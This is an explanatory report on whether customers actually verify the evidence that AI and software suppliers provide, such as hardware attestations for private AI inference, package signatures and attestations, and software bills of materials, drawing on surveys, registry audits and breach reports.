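# Whether customers run the checks that AI assurance depends on

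## What customers are asked to check, and why AI assurance relies on it

AI assurance gives people outside a company reasons to believe what the company says about its AI systems, such as which model answers their requests, who can read their data, and which safety tests the model has passed. Contracts and auditors' reports can provide these reasons. Suppliers now also offer technical evidence, including signatures and hardware reports, that the recipient, usually a customer, can check with software. The protection this evidence provides often depends on whether the customer runs the check.

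Cohere, a Canadian AI company, opened a service of this kind on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service runs a customer's model on hardware that encrypts the memory in use, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompts. Customers cannot see from outside whether the memory is encrypted, so the hardware issues a signed statement of the software it has loaded. Cohere's customer documentation, *Remote Attestation*, describes this as a change from "trust us" to "verify it yourself". A small program on the customer's side automatically checks the statement before sending any data, and refuses the connection if the check fails. Cohere leaves the rest of the verification to the customer, who can check another certificate that comes with every response and can rebuild the software from its source code to see what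 the approved version contains.

If no customer or outside reviewer ever rebuilds the software, the service still works the same way. The automatic check confirms that the machine has loaded the approved version, but only the supplier's staff have inspected that version. Customers therefore still have to trust the supplier, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

Other providers make the same offer, some in stronger terms. Tinfoil (2025) told customers that they need not trust anyone and could verify everything themselves. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt with every response, for the customer to fetch and verify. OpenAI began testing a private service with a few customers in November 2026. The idea also applies beyond privacy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside protected hardware and publishing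 the signed results in a public registry. Users would then receive proof with each answer that it came from the model that earned the published score, and they would check that proof themselves.

In November 2026, an early failure of such services came to light through a security company's test, not through a customer checking a receipt. Dragos had planted about two million fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited for someone to use them, which exposed three breached providers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, then dropped three of them and removed 125 endpoints from its list of services that keep no data, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). One of the three was apparently Phala. According to Miller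 (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Phala's breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the protected hardware did not help.

### The basic tools

A hash, or digest, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not who made them.

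A digital signature also identifies who produced a file. The producer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the file has not changed since. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that this method requires producers to create signatures and consumers or intermediaries to verify them. They add that limited incentives make this hard to achieve in practice.

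A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, such as a website or a chip. It is only as trustworthy as the party that signs it. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that the guarantees of Apple's private AI service rest on Apple's own chip, so the operator and the source of trust are in effect one company.

Remote attestation is a signed hardware report of which software a distant machine has loaded. A chip in that machine hashes the software at startup and signs the hashes with a built-in key. At the other end, a verifier (the checking software or procedure, not the person or company running it) compares the hashes with a list of approved values. A passing result identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in its model-serving program, inside the protected environment, and could have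 observed confidential requests on that server while they were being processed.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions. Suppliers use these logs to list the hashes of the software they release. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that an entry does not prove that anybody inspected the software. However, logging keeps an operator from quietly deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards.

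A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. If someone finds a flaw in a component, anyone who has the list can search it for that component. Such lists can matter a great deal because, by one estimate Kalu and Davis cite, open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways wrote them long before AI developers did. An AI safety case may include the premise that customers can verify which model they are using, in which case it also needs evidence that somebody does verify it.

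### Six steps from evidence to protection

A downstream party is anyone who receives a product or service and could check evidence about it, such as a user, a developer or a customer organisation. There are six steps between the supplier's evidence and that party's safety. The table shows these steps for a developer who downloads a signed program.

| Step | The signed download | What failure looks like |
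|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | The producer signs the release and posts the signature and public key. | The release has no signature, or only the previous release has one. |
| 2. Received | The signature and key reach the developer along with the program. | The developer's company keeps its own copy of the program and never copied the signature. |
| 3. Checked | The developer runs the verifier. | The developer installs the program at once, and it works normally. |
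| 4. Checked correctly | The verifier tests the file against the right producer's key. | The verifier accepts any valid signature, including one the attacker made. |
| 5. Acted on | The check fails and the developer does not install the program. | A warning appears and the developer clicks past it. |
| 6. Reported | The developer tells the producer or the site that hosts the program. | The developer deletes the file and says nothing, while others go on installing it. |

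A failure at the third step is the hardest to notice, because the developer's program works the same whether the check was passed or skipped. A failure at the fourth can be worse, because the developer now has a reason to be confident. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?*, which re-tests AI providers' attestations every day, noted in May 2026 that Phala's open verifier read signed statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking the signatures. The registry had built on the same code and had the same gap. The protocol can also be at fault. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client working as designed could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

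The fifth step depends largely on whether the software leaves the decision to a person. A system fails closed if it automatically stops the download, connection or request when a check fails, as Cohere's client-side program does. The sixth step, reporting the failure, matters to everyone except the party that ran the check, which is already safe. Even then, a report may change little. Miller writes that an open-source developer had described problems similar to the bypass mode at Phala before the breach.

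Losses compound across the steps. If, for illustration, each of the first five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the one before it does, the evidence protects about 59% of downloads (0.9 to the fifth power). A supplier that signs every release has completed only the first step, and the success rate of any one step is a poor guide to the share of downloads protected.

### Three roles for a customer's check

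The checking rate is the share of downstream parties, or of uses, for which someone runs the check. How high it has to be depends on the check's purpose.

A check may be there to block harm to the customer who runs it. In May 2026, a client program compared the DeepSeek model it had requested with the model named in the provider's evidence and found that the provider had silently substituted a Qwen model. The check protected that client, but not users whose software made no such comparison. An argument that relies on blocking to protect all customers therefore requires that nearly every use is checked correctly and that a failed check stops the request. Designers sometimes include the customer's check as a condition of the guarantee. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) says that even the operator cannot read a user's prompts, assuming the user "either runs or inspects" the relevant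 code. Checks that protect the supplier can be harder to skip. In a design from Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the model's owner releases the key to the model only after verifying the machine, so if the owner forgets to check, the model is not delivered.

A check may instead deter the supplier, who behaves well because somebody might look. A low rate of checking can be enough for this, but only if the fault reaches the people who check, they tell others, and the supplier loses something by being caught. A uniform fault, which every downstream party receives, will reach them, but a targeted fault, served only to chosen parties, may not. Phala's loss was large. By Miller's account, OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November. A transparency log helps deterrence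 by keeping the evidence, so a reviewer who looks a year later can still find the bad build. Deterrence works less well against mistakes. Volunteers reviewed NEAR AI's published software and flagged an unprotected control route well before the attack, but they missed the two further flaws that the intruder needed.

The third possibility is that the check only provides information. A company files an SBOM with its purchasing records, or a program stores attestations that no rule refers to. The Trusted Computing Group says that a verifier that merely logs attestations where nobody checks them has no effect on security. The record may still be useful later. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. For that purpose, nobody needs to check the record before the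 dispute, provided that someone has kept the evidence. But such a record cannot support a claim that customers would have stopped the harm.

Suppliers' wording tends to blur these roles. Sun and Guzzo (2026) say in *Private AI*, their presentation of TikTok's system, "You don't have to take our word for it; you can check." This is accurate if some reviewer has the means to check, but it does not claim that ordinary users do so. A reader who takes it as a promise of blocking is assuming a rate of checking that nobody has stated.

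### Why good figures are scarce

A supplier can count the signatures it issues, but the check happens on the customer's machine. On servers with AMD processors, Cohere's client-side program examines the evidence and records the result in the customer's own environment, under a key that exists only while the program runs. The supplier might count requests for evidence, which would measure the second step, but it would need a report from the customer to learn the outcome. This arrangement makes sense, because a check run by the supplier would require customers to trust the supplier, which the check is meant to avoid. But it makes more independent checks harder to study, because they leave fewer traces.

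Downloads are also an awkward denominator for a verification rate. Kalu and Davis note that automated build systems account for a significant fraction of software downloads, so a million downloads do not represent a million people deciding whether to verify. Many companies also keep a local copy of the packages they use, so one download from the original host can serve a thousand developers. The rate per download can therefore differ widely from the rate per organisation for the same package.

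Surveys reach people whom server records miss, but they don't record whether a check ran. A security manager who says "we verify signatures" may be describing a written policy, a tool that somebody installed, or a check that ran that morning and would have stopped the installation if it had failed. Respondents also know which answer sounds responsible. Studies of research prototypes usually don't measure whether users run the checks. Schnabl and colleagues measured speed, cost and benchmark scores, with 500 prompts for each benchmark. Their results show that a user could receive a checkable answer, but not how many users would check it.

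Even careful public monitoring covers only part of the chain. The May 2026 snapshot of the *Is private inference real yet?* registry lists 22 entries from four providers. Eleven returned a processor attestation that passed the registry's test, and one passed every layer that the registry requires. Some of the gaps came from servers that did not answer. Tinfoil's entries showed nothing in the automated test, but the registry's human reviewers gave Tinfoil the better of their two ratings. These figures measure whether providers published evidence and whether it passed on an expert's verifier, but not how many customers ran a verifier themselves.

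## Signatures on software packages and container images

Software distributors have used signatures for much longer than AI providers have offered attestations, so researchers know more about what recipients do with signatures. Microsoft announced its signing system for programs in June 1996, as Kalu and Davis recount, and Linux distributions such as Debian built signatures into their installers. Developers now get much of their code from public sites called registries, which host packages of reusable code. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. Docker Hub hosts container images, each of which holds a program and the other software it needs to run.

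On Maven Central, a package's maintainer signs each release with a private key before uploading it. On npm, the registry signs packages after maintainers upload them. Signing by the registry is less work for maintainers, but users cannot detect changes made to a package inside the registry, as Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues point out in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

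To check a signature, the recipient has to find the matching public key. Maven Central uses PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a signing and encryption system that PyPI also supported until 2023. PGP users usually post their public keys on keyservers, which are public directories. Schorlemmer and colleagues tested eight keyservers and found that only four worked reliably. A verifier then checks whether the signature matches the key, whether the key has expired, and whether its owner has revoked it.

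A valid signature means little if the recipient doesn't know whose key made it. Anyone can create a key and attach any name to it, so an attacker who replaces a package can sign the replacement with a new key, post that key on a keyserver, and have the signature verify as valid. PyPI's *Attestation internals* contrasts a useful result, "Alice signed for foo," with a bare "Key 0x1234... signed for foo." To get the useful result, the recipient must already know which key or identity belongs to the real maintainer. Even then, the signature shows only where the package came from. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, the signature does not show whether users should trust that source or whether somebody added malicious code before the build.

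### How many packages carry a usable signature

PyPI accepted PGP signatures for years before finding that they were of little use. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft reported a May 2023 audit which found that maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 keys, over the previous three years. The auditors could not find about 30% of the keys on major keyservers, and they could not meaningfully verify nearly half of the rest. Stufft defined meaningful verification as requiring a valid signature and an unexpired key with identity information that could show whether it is the right key. Only 36% of all the keys met this standard. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

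In the developers' discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant recalled counting signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016, without testing whether they were valid, compared with 0.3% in 2023. Another blamed part of the decline on PyPI's administrators, who had hinted for years that they would drop the feature. OpenStack, a large open-source project, had decided to publish its signatures on a separate site, so PyPI's count leaves them out. The 4% and 0.3% figures measure the first step, publishing signatures, and the audit of keys gives some evidence about the second, whether recipients could obtain what they needed to check them. Neither the figures nor the audit measures how many people ran a check.

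Schorlemmer and colleagues compared PyPI with three other registries to find out what makes maintainers sign. They took packages with at least five versions published between 2015 and 2023 and tested any signatures they found. They covered every qualifying package except on Maven Central, where they used a random sample of about 50,000. The registries had different rules and tools, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each, assuming that maintainers otherwise behave alike. The table gives their results for 2023, counted by file on Maven Central and PyPI, by labelled image version on Docker Hub, and by recorded change to a model on Hugging Face, the main public registry for AI models.

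| Registry | Policy on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Mandatory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Only Maven Central, the registry that required signatures, got many. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its tool does not let anyone upload an invalid one. News of attacks made little difference to signing, and the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders used a software supplier to reach its customers, had no discernible effect in any of the registries. Starting to sign seems to be the hard part. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have its next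 release signed.

High failure rates may also discourage recipients from checking signatures. More than a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central failed in 2023, and over 99% of the failures came from problems with public keys, such as an expired key or one that the researchers could not find. A company that blocked every package with a failed signature would therefore block many harmless ones. Upgrading would usually not help, because only 26.7% of the packages with expired keys had a newer version with an unexpired key. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted any key that had expired by the time they tested it, so some of these signatures were valid when the package was released. But a developer who checks an old package today gets the same error and has to decide whether an attack or a forgotten key renewal caused it.

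### AI model files

Hugging Face had the lowest rate of signing in the study. Maintainers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes made to models in 2023, and Hugging Face marked 296 of these signatures as verified. A signature on Hugging Face covers one change, not the whole model, so a model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. A verified mark on the latest change gives users no assurance about the earlier ones.

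Users could not run the check for themselves either. Hugging Face keeps the public keys that maintainers give it but did not publish them, and its engineers declined when the researchers asked for access. Anyone downloading a model had to trust Hugging Face's mark on the website. In 2023, almost no models had a signature to check. These figures are now three years old, and few people then had a reason to sign models. Still, they are a poor starting point for a safety argument that expects customers to check a signature to confirm that the model they downloaded is the one a laboratory tested.

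### How many recipients check

Docker has published a rare figure on how often recipients check signatures. Its signing system, Docker Content Trust, came out in 2015 and was off by default. Users had to enable it on their own machines, and the Docker program would then check signatures and refuse to pull (download) any image that failed. By July 2025, fewer than 0.05% of pulls from Docker Hub used the system, according to Docker (2025).

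This figure is the share of uses in which the recipient ran the check, which is the third step. The share of companies that check can be very different. The figure also leaves out people who verify images with newer tools. A shortage of signatures cannot fully explain the figure, because Docker had signed its own curated collection, the Docker Official Images. The default setting probably matters more. As Docker (2026) explains, an ordinary pull never contacted the signature service, so users would have found the option only if they had looked for it.

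In August 2025, the certificates behind Docker's official images began to expire, and the Docker program had no practical way to refresh the copies it had stored. Pulls of those images then started to fail for the few users who had signature checking switched on. As a workaround, Docker suggested switching it off. Everyone else could still pull the same images.

Docker is now retiring the system completely. It held short planned outages in July and August 2026 to expose any build systems that still depended on the service, and has set the final shutdown for 8 December 2026. Users who want to keep checking images can move to a newer signing tool, Cosign or Notation, and add software that refuses to run unsigned images. They can also request an image by its hash.

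For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their organisations sign their finished products. Only three reported verifying signatures on the outside packages that go into those products, mainly for commercial software. Two, from the same organisation, reported verifying the signature on a build before deploying it.

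One interviewee worked for a cloud security vendor that signed hundreds of container images a day. Setting up the system took what the interviewee called "a pretty significant engineering effort," but as far as they knew, none of the vendor's customers verified the signatures. Another interviewee said that probably everyone on their team signed their code changes, but the team didn't really verify the signatures. If somebody stopped signing, the interviewee said, "I don't think much would really happen." Others described signing as a box to tick for a regulator or a customer.

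Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common signature checking is across the industry, but they probably overstate it. The researchers recruited through the organising committee of a cloud-software conference and through professional contacts, and many interviewees build security tools for a living. If few people in this group check signatures on the packages they use, ordinary software companies are unlikely to do so more often.

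The interviewees' reasons were that open-source packages rarely carry signatures and that knowing who signed a package does not make the signer trustworthy. Many of them scan packages for known flaws, rebuild them from source code or keep reviewed copies in-house. These methods can catch problems that a signature would miss, so a team may still be careful about what it installs even if it ignores the signatures that suppliers provide as evidence.

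Individual developers leave more of the work to other people. The developers of pip, the standard installer for Python packages, asked 164 users how often they audit a package's code before installing it. 134 (82%) said rarely or never, and 12 said always or frequently. These figures don't measure how often users check signatures, which takes far less time than reading the code. The users explained that they lacked the time or expertise, stuck to popular packages, and relied on the Python community to find and report problems.

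Some also assumed that the installer was already protecting them. A nuclear physicist checked hashes on files downloaded by hand but not on packages installed with pip, expecting pip to check those. Pip can compare each download with a list of hashes that the user supplies, but the people who had tried this disliked it. One called the error messages "too annoying and loud", and another found it tiresome to list a hash for every package. The researchers recommended that pip check hashes by default and let users turn the check off.

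### PyPI's attestations and Sigstore

In late 2024 PyPI introduced a replacement for PGP signatures, called attestations, under the Python standard PEP 740. A PyPI attestation is a signed statement that a particular publisher, usually an automated process in the project's own code repository, uploaded a particular file. These attestations are unrelated to the hardware attestation reports that AI services issue.

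The new system replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones. It builds on trusted publishing, in which a project tells PyPI in advance which automated process may upload its releases. When that process runs, the company hosting it, such as GitHub, issues a short-lived token that identifies the process. The process creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the process's identity. The process signs the package's name and hash with the private key, which it can then discard. Sigstore records the event in a transparency log. PyPI then checks the signature and the identity, and rejects any attestation it can't verify.

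Sigstore solves most of the problems that made PGP signatures unusable. Maintainers have no key to lose or renew, recipients don't have to search keyservers, and the certificate names a code repository that a person can recognise. But everyone has to trust Sigstore to issue certificates honestly, though outsiders can audit its logs.

Far more packages are now published with signatures. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation, compared with the 0.3% that had PGP signatures in 2023. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing. Much of the increase is probably because the official tool for publishing from GitHub has created attestations automatically since October 2024, so many maintainers did not have to do anything. Popular packages can lag behind. *Attestations*, a post by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the system, reported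 that only 5% of PyPI's 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations in the first weeks, though about two-thirds of the 360 had not released a new version since the launch. On npm, which has a similar scheme, *I audited the top 50 npm packages* found attestations of origin on six of the 50 most-downloaded packages in April 2026.

All these figures again measure publication. PyPI's check at upload is an improvement because recipients will no longer find attestations that nobody can verify. But it protects against bad uploads, not against a fault at PyPI. Trail of Bits acknowledged at the launch that downstream verification was "notably missing" and that users still had to trust PyPI to pass the attestations on honestly.

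Two years later, the common installers have not closed this gap. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* (2026) reports that neither pip nor its rival uv checks attestations automatically when it installs a package. Trail of Bits was working on a way to add such checks to pip but had not released it. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) lists no attestation check among the highlights of pip 26.2, though it does list an option that stops pip from turning on its strict hash checking automatically. Pip 26.3, released in November 2026, had attestations of its own, and PyPI's *pip* (2026) page showed people installing it that the registry had verified them.

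Users can run the check separately. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a command that checks signatures and attestations and returns an error if any are missing or invalid. ONNX, a project that maintains a widely used format for AI models, tells users of its Python library to install an extra tool and give it the name of the repository they expect. The build tool rattler-build can verify attestations on the source code it downloads, but only if the user turns on its experimental features and names the expected publisher. In each case someone has to know that the check exists, and none of the projects reports how many people use it.

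Maintainers can build stricter rules into package installers. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the new version would, by default, run installation scripts only from packages the developer has approved and refuse packages from remote web addresses unless the developer allows them.

Python lock files also offer a partial check. They record the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, and a new standard format can record each package's publisher as well. In snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard, suggests that reviewers look for publishers that change or disappear when someone updates the file. This could have caught an attack like the one on LiteLLM, a Python package, in March 2026. The attacker uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.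 Comparing hashes would not have exposed these versions because their hashes were valid. If earlier versions had carried attestations, the new ones would have stood out by lacking them, though a person would still have had to notice the missing lines and object.

Other attacks would have passed even a perfect check. In May 2026, an intruder got into the automated release process of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. All of them had valid attestations, according to *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a post by the security vendor getcommit.dev. The attestations were accurate, since the packages came from TanStack's release process. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) concludes from a year of such attacks that registries can verify identity, but that identity is often not what users most need to know.

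### Whether a few expert checkers are enough

When PyPI dropped PGP, one developer objected in the discussion thread that the number of signed uploads was irrelevant as long as some people could check the packages whose signers they knew. Volunteers and companies who repackage OpenStack for Linux distributions, for example, knew where to find its signatures and used them to make sure that nobody had tampered with the files they got from PyPI. Anyone who then installed the distribution's copy benefited from that check without running one.

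Experts also use attestations to investigate attacks. After intruders compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition, responders could trace the attack because the project used trusted publishing and attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Outsiders can sometimes find signs of an attack without attestations. Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions of LiteLLM and axios, a JavaScript package, had both appeared without a matching release on GitHub. Reporting a malicious package can protect everyone who has not yet installed it. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

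An expert who finds the problem the next morning helps to end the attack, but too late for people who installed the package in those first hours. One of the TanStack packages had 16.8 million downloads a week, or about 100,000 an hour. Many of those downloads would have fetched an older version, but a malicious release of such a package can still reach many machines before anyone reports it.

Experts can also miss a targeted fault. Many companies get packages through their own mirror or proxy, or carry them by hand into a network with no internet connection. Kalu and Davis argue that signatures matter most in these cases, because the registry's security controls don't protect a file after it leaves the registry. If somebody alters a package on one company's mirror, experts who download it from PyPI will see the genuine version, so only a check inside that company can catch the altered one.

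Experts may not be checking either. The pip users who never audited anything were counting on more knowledgeable people to do it. Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 such people, and 15 did not report verifying signatures on the packages they used. The Linux packagers are a better model for a supplier who wants to rely on expert checkers, because they had a specific job, knew where the signatures were, and passed on the copy they had checked.

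## Software inventories that are produced but little used

A signature can show who supplied a program, but a recipient needs a software bill of materials (SBOM) to see whose code is inside it. People usually argue for SBOMs by citing Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained Log4j as a hidden dependency, meaning that another component had brought it in. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) points out that organisations with an SBOM could quickly look up whether they had the affected version.

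An SBOM lowers the recipient's risk only if the recipient obtains it, loads it into software that can read it, matches the components to known vulnerabilities, judges whether an attacker could exploit each match in this particular product, and acts on the answer. Unlike a signature check, which can be done once when the file arrives, the matching has to continue for as long as the product is in use, because researchers keep finding flaws in old components.

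### One vulnerable library

Suppose a company buys a web application that contains dicer, a JavaScript package with a vulnerability listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2022-24434. The company asks the supplier for an SBOM, receives one, and loads it into a scanner, a program that looks up each component in vulnerability databases.

The scanner needs an identifier it can match. Two kinds are common. A package URL gives the package's registry, name and usually its version, while Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) gives a vendor, product and version under a US government naming scheme. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven scanners on 16 specially written SBOMs. The first two rows of the table show the results for dicer, and the third shows a test in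 which the component had no identifier.

| Identifier in the SBOM | Scanners that reported the flaw | Scanners that gave a usable warning | Scanners that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package URL | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| CPE | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The two scanners that missed the flaw when given the package URL found it once the researchers filled in an optional version field. When given the CPE name, five of the seven missed it without a usable warning. Some displayed the component without having looked it up. The company would have seen a clean result and had no reason to doubt it.

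The researchers chose awkward cases on purpose, and several developers fixed their scanners after hearing the results, so these are not error rates for everyday use. But such cases do occur. When Rosso and colleagues examined four SBOMs that commercial security firms had prepared for a large European company, they found more than 100 components with no identifier.

If the scanner does report dicer, somebody has to find out whether the application ever runs the flawed code. A buyer of commercial software usually doesn't have the source code, so they have to ask the supplier. They also can't replace dicer inside the supplier's product. They can install an update if the supplier offers one, turn off the affected feature, or disconnect the server from the internet until a fix arrives.

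### How often recipients get SBOMs and use them

At the end of 2025, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations about software bills of materials (SBOMs) and received 334 responses. The table gives the main results on use from its report, *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (June 2026), and the step each result measures.

| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you receive SBOMs for commercial software you buy? | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% | Receipt |
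| Do your supplier contracts require SBOMs? | Mandatory 10%, case by case 37% | Whether buyers ask |
| How many of your suppliers provide adequate SBOMs? | A quarter or fewer, for 45% of respondents | Receipt of a usable list |
| How large is the gap between generating SBOMs and using them? | Moderate 44%, significant 23%, closed 7% | Respondents' own estimate of use |

None of these figures measures how often buyers check SBOMs. The first comes closest to setting an upper limit, because a buyer who never receives an SBOM cannot check it. The last is based on respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and one person could call a practice a moderate gap where another would call it a significant one.

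Most respondents were large companies (about 65% had more than 250 employees), and over 80% said that the Cyber Resilience Act, the new EU law on the security of digital products, directly affects them. These organisations have more reason than most to care about SBOMs, and someone at each was interested enough to answer a survey about them, so the average software customer probably receives fewer SBOMs and does less with them. The survey may also understate how much respondents receive and use SBOMs, because many of them make software and may know more about the SBOMs they produce than about those their purchasing department receives. According to ENISA, most respondents did not know whether or how their organisation consumed SBOMs.

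Organisations are further along in producing software bills of materials (SBOMs) than in using them. In the survey, 78% of respondents said their organisation had started to adopt SBOMs, although more than half of those were still at the pilot or limited stage. 74% had at least partly automated generating SBOMs, while 51% had at least partly automated using them to handle vulnerabilities.

Open-source projects rarely publish SBOMs. The SESAM project's *Beyond just a list of dependencies* describes a search of 26,823 GitHub repositories for SBOMs that served a real purpose, such as compliance, and were not just test files. Only 0.56% of the repositories had one.

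Another survey, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024), seems to show much heavier use. Of 31 practitioners who said they consume SBOMs, 11 used them daily and another nine weekly. The researchers found these people by searching GitHub for contributors to projects with SBOM files and by posting on SBOM mailing lists, and they acknowledge that people interested in the topic were more likely to reply. In a separate group of 22 contributors to critical open-source projects, nine had never come across SBOMs and seven knew of them but had not adopted them.

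Both sets of results can be true because the surveys covered different groups. Stalnaker and colleagues asked people who already use SBOMs how often they use them, while ENISA asked organisations how often their suppliers send them. If, for example, one organisation in ten had someone who uses SBOMs, and two-thirds of those people used them every week, the weekly rate across all organisations would be under 7%.

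Regular users of SBOMs may also be reading ones that no supplier sent them. In *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023), one developer said that their organisation tries to generate its own SBOMs for outside components because many arrive without one. This security practice may work better than waiting for suppliers, but it doesn't show that customers check the evidence suppliers publish, which anyone running an assurance scheme would need to know.

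Reviews of the research can blur the distinction between producing SBOMs and using them. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that practitioners use SBOMs for security, though not widely. Part of its evidence is a survey of 134 developers in which nearly half said they maintain detailed SBOMs, which measures production. It also counts the growing number of academic papers as a sign of use.

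Forecasts deserve even more caution. An earlier Linux Foundation survey, cited by Stalnaker and colleagues, estimated that 78% of organisations would be using SBOMs by 2022 and 88% by 2023. At the end of 2025, only 34% of ENISA's respondents had moved beyond limited adoption. The two surveys covered different organisations, so this is an imperfect test of the forecast, but it is still a reason to doubt the ENISA respondents' prediction that 79% of their organisations will be ready when the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies.

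### Why the lists go unused

In 2022, recipients had few tools for reading SBOMs. Three-quarters of the 65 practitioners whom Xia and colleagues surveyed agreed that tools for consuming them were significantly limited, and one consultant imagined a buyer asking, "what do I do with the SBOMs?" Scanners are now easy to get, and some are free. The remaining problems are poor-quality lists, too many false alarms, and no one assigned to deal with them.

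Many SBOMs are incomplete. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that agreement between tools on which packages a program contains was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. OpenAI's gym, a Python library for training AI systems by trial and error, shows how packages can be missed. Its developers list 15 packages it needs, many with a range of acceptable versions. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou ran two popular SBOM generators on that list for *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), and both found only the five packages with an exact version. They then used a package manager to identify every package that gym would install, including those that other packages bring in, and saved the result in a lock file. When run on the lock file, both generators listed the same 32 packages.

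The same method gave perfect agreement between the two generators on every project with a usable lock file. The researchers also report 100% accuracy, but they measured it against the lock files themselves, so it shows that the generators copy a lock file correctly, not that the file matches what runs on a customer's machine. Usually only the supplier can apply this remedy, because customers who buy a finished program don't get the lock file.

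Customers also have little way to tell whether a supplier has left something out of an SBOM. An interviewee told Xia and colleagues that a release engineer might change an SBOM at the last minute to keep the customer from rejecting the product. A signature on the SBOM would not expose the change, because the supplier would sign the altered version.

Accurate lists can also produce many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues scanned accurate SBOMs for 16 open-source projects and checked each alert against the source code. They confirmed nine of the 113 alerts, so 92% were false alarms. Ten of the alerts concerned version 3.0.1 of activesupport, a large Ruby library, and almost all ten involved attacks over the web. The scanner correctly identified a vulnerable version, but the project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules. A developer investigating these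 alerts would have found nothing to fix.

Sixteen projects are too few for a general estimate, and the researchers may have missed unusual ways to exploit a flaw. One of Xia's interviewees, a former hacker, warned that attackers can combine several flaws that look harmless on their own. Still, a team that finds one real problem in every dozen alerts will be tempted to stop reading them. Better vulnerability data would help teams filter out false alerts. By checking whether a project called the vulnerable functions, Zhou and colleagues cut the 113 alerts to 42 without losing any of the nine real ones. They could automate this for the Go programming language, whose vulnerability database names the affected functions, but most databases give that information only in ordinary text.

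Suppliers can save their customers a great deal of sorting by sending a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement about whether a known flaw affects their product. In ENISA's survey, 76% of respondents rated this kind of information as important or critical. However, customers who rely on it have to trust the supplier on the hardest question. One of Xia's interviewees observed that the only way to prove a "not affected" statement wrong is to build a working attack. In the test by Rosso and colleagues, only one of the seven scanners used a VEX statement to remove an alert that no longer applied.

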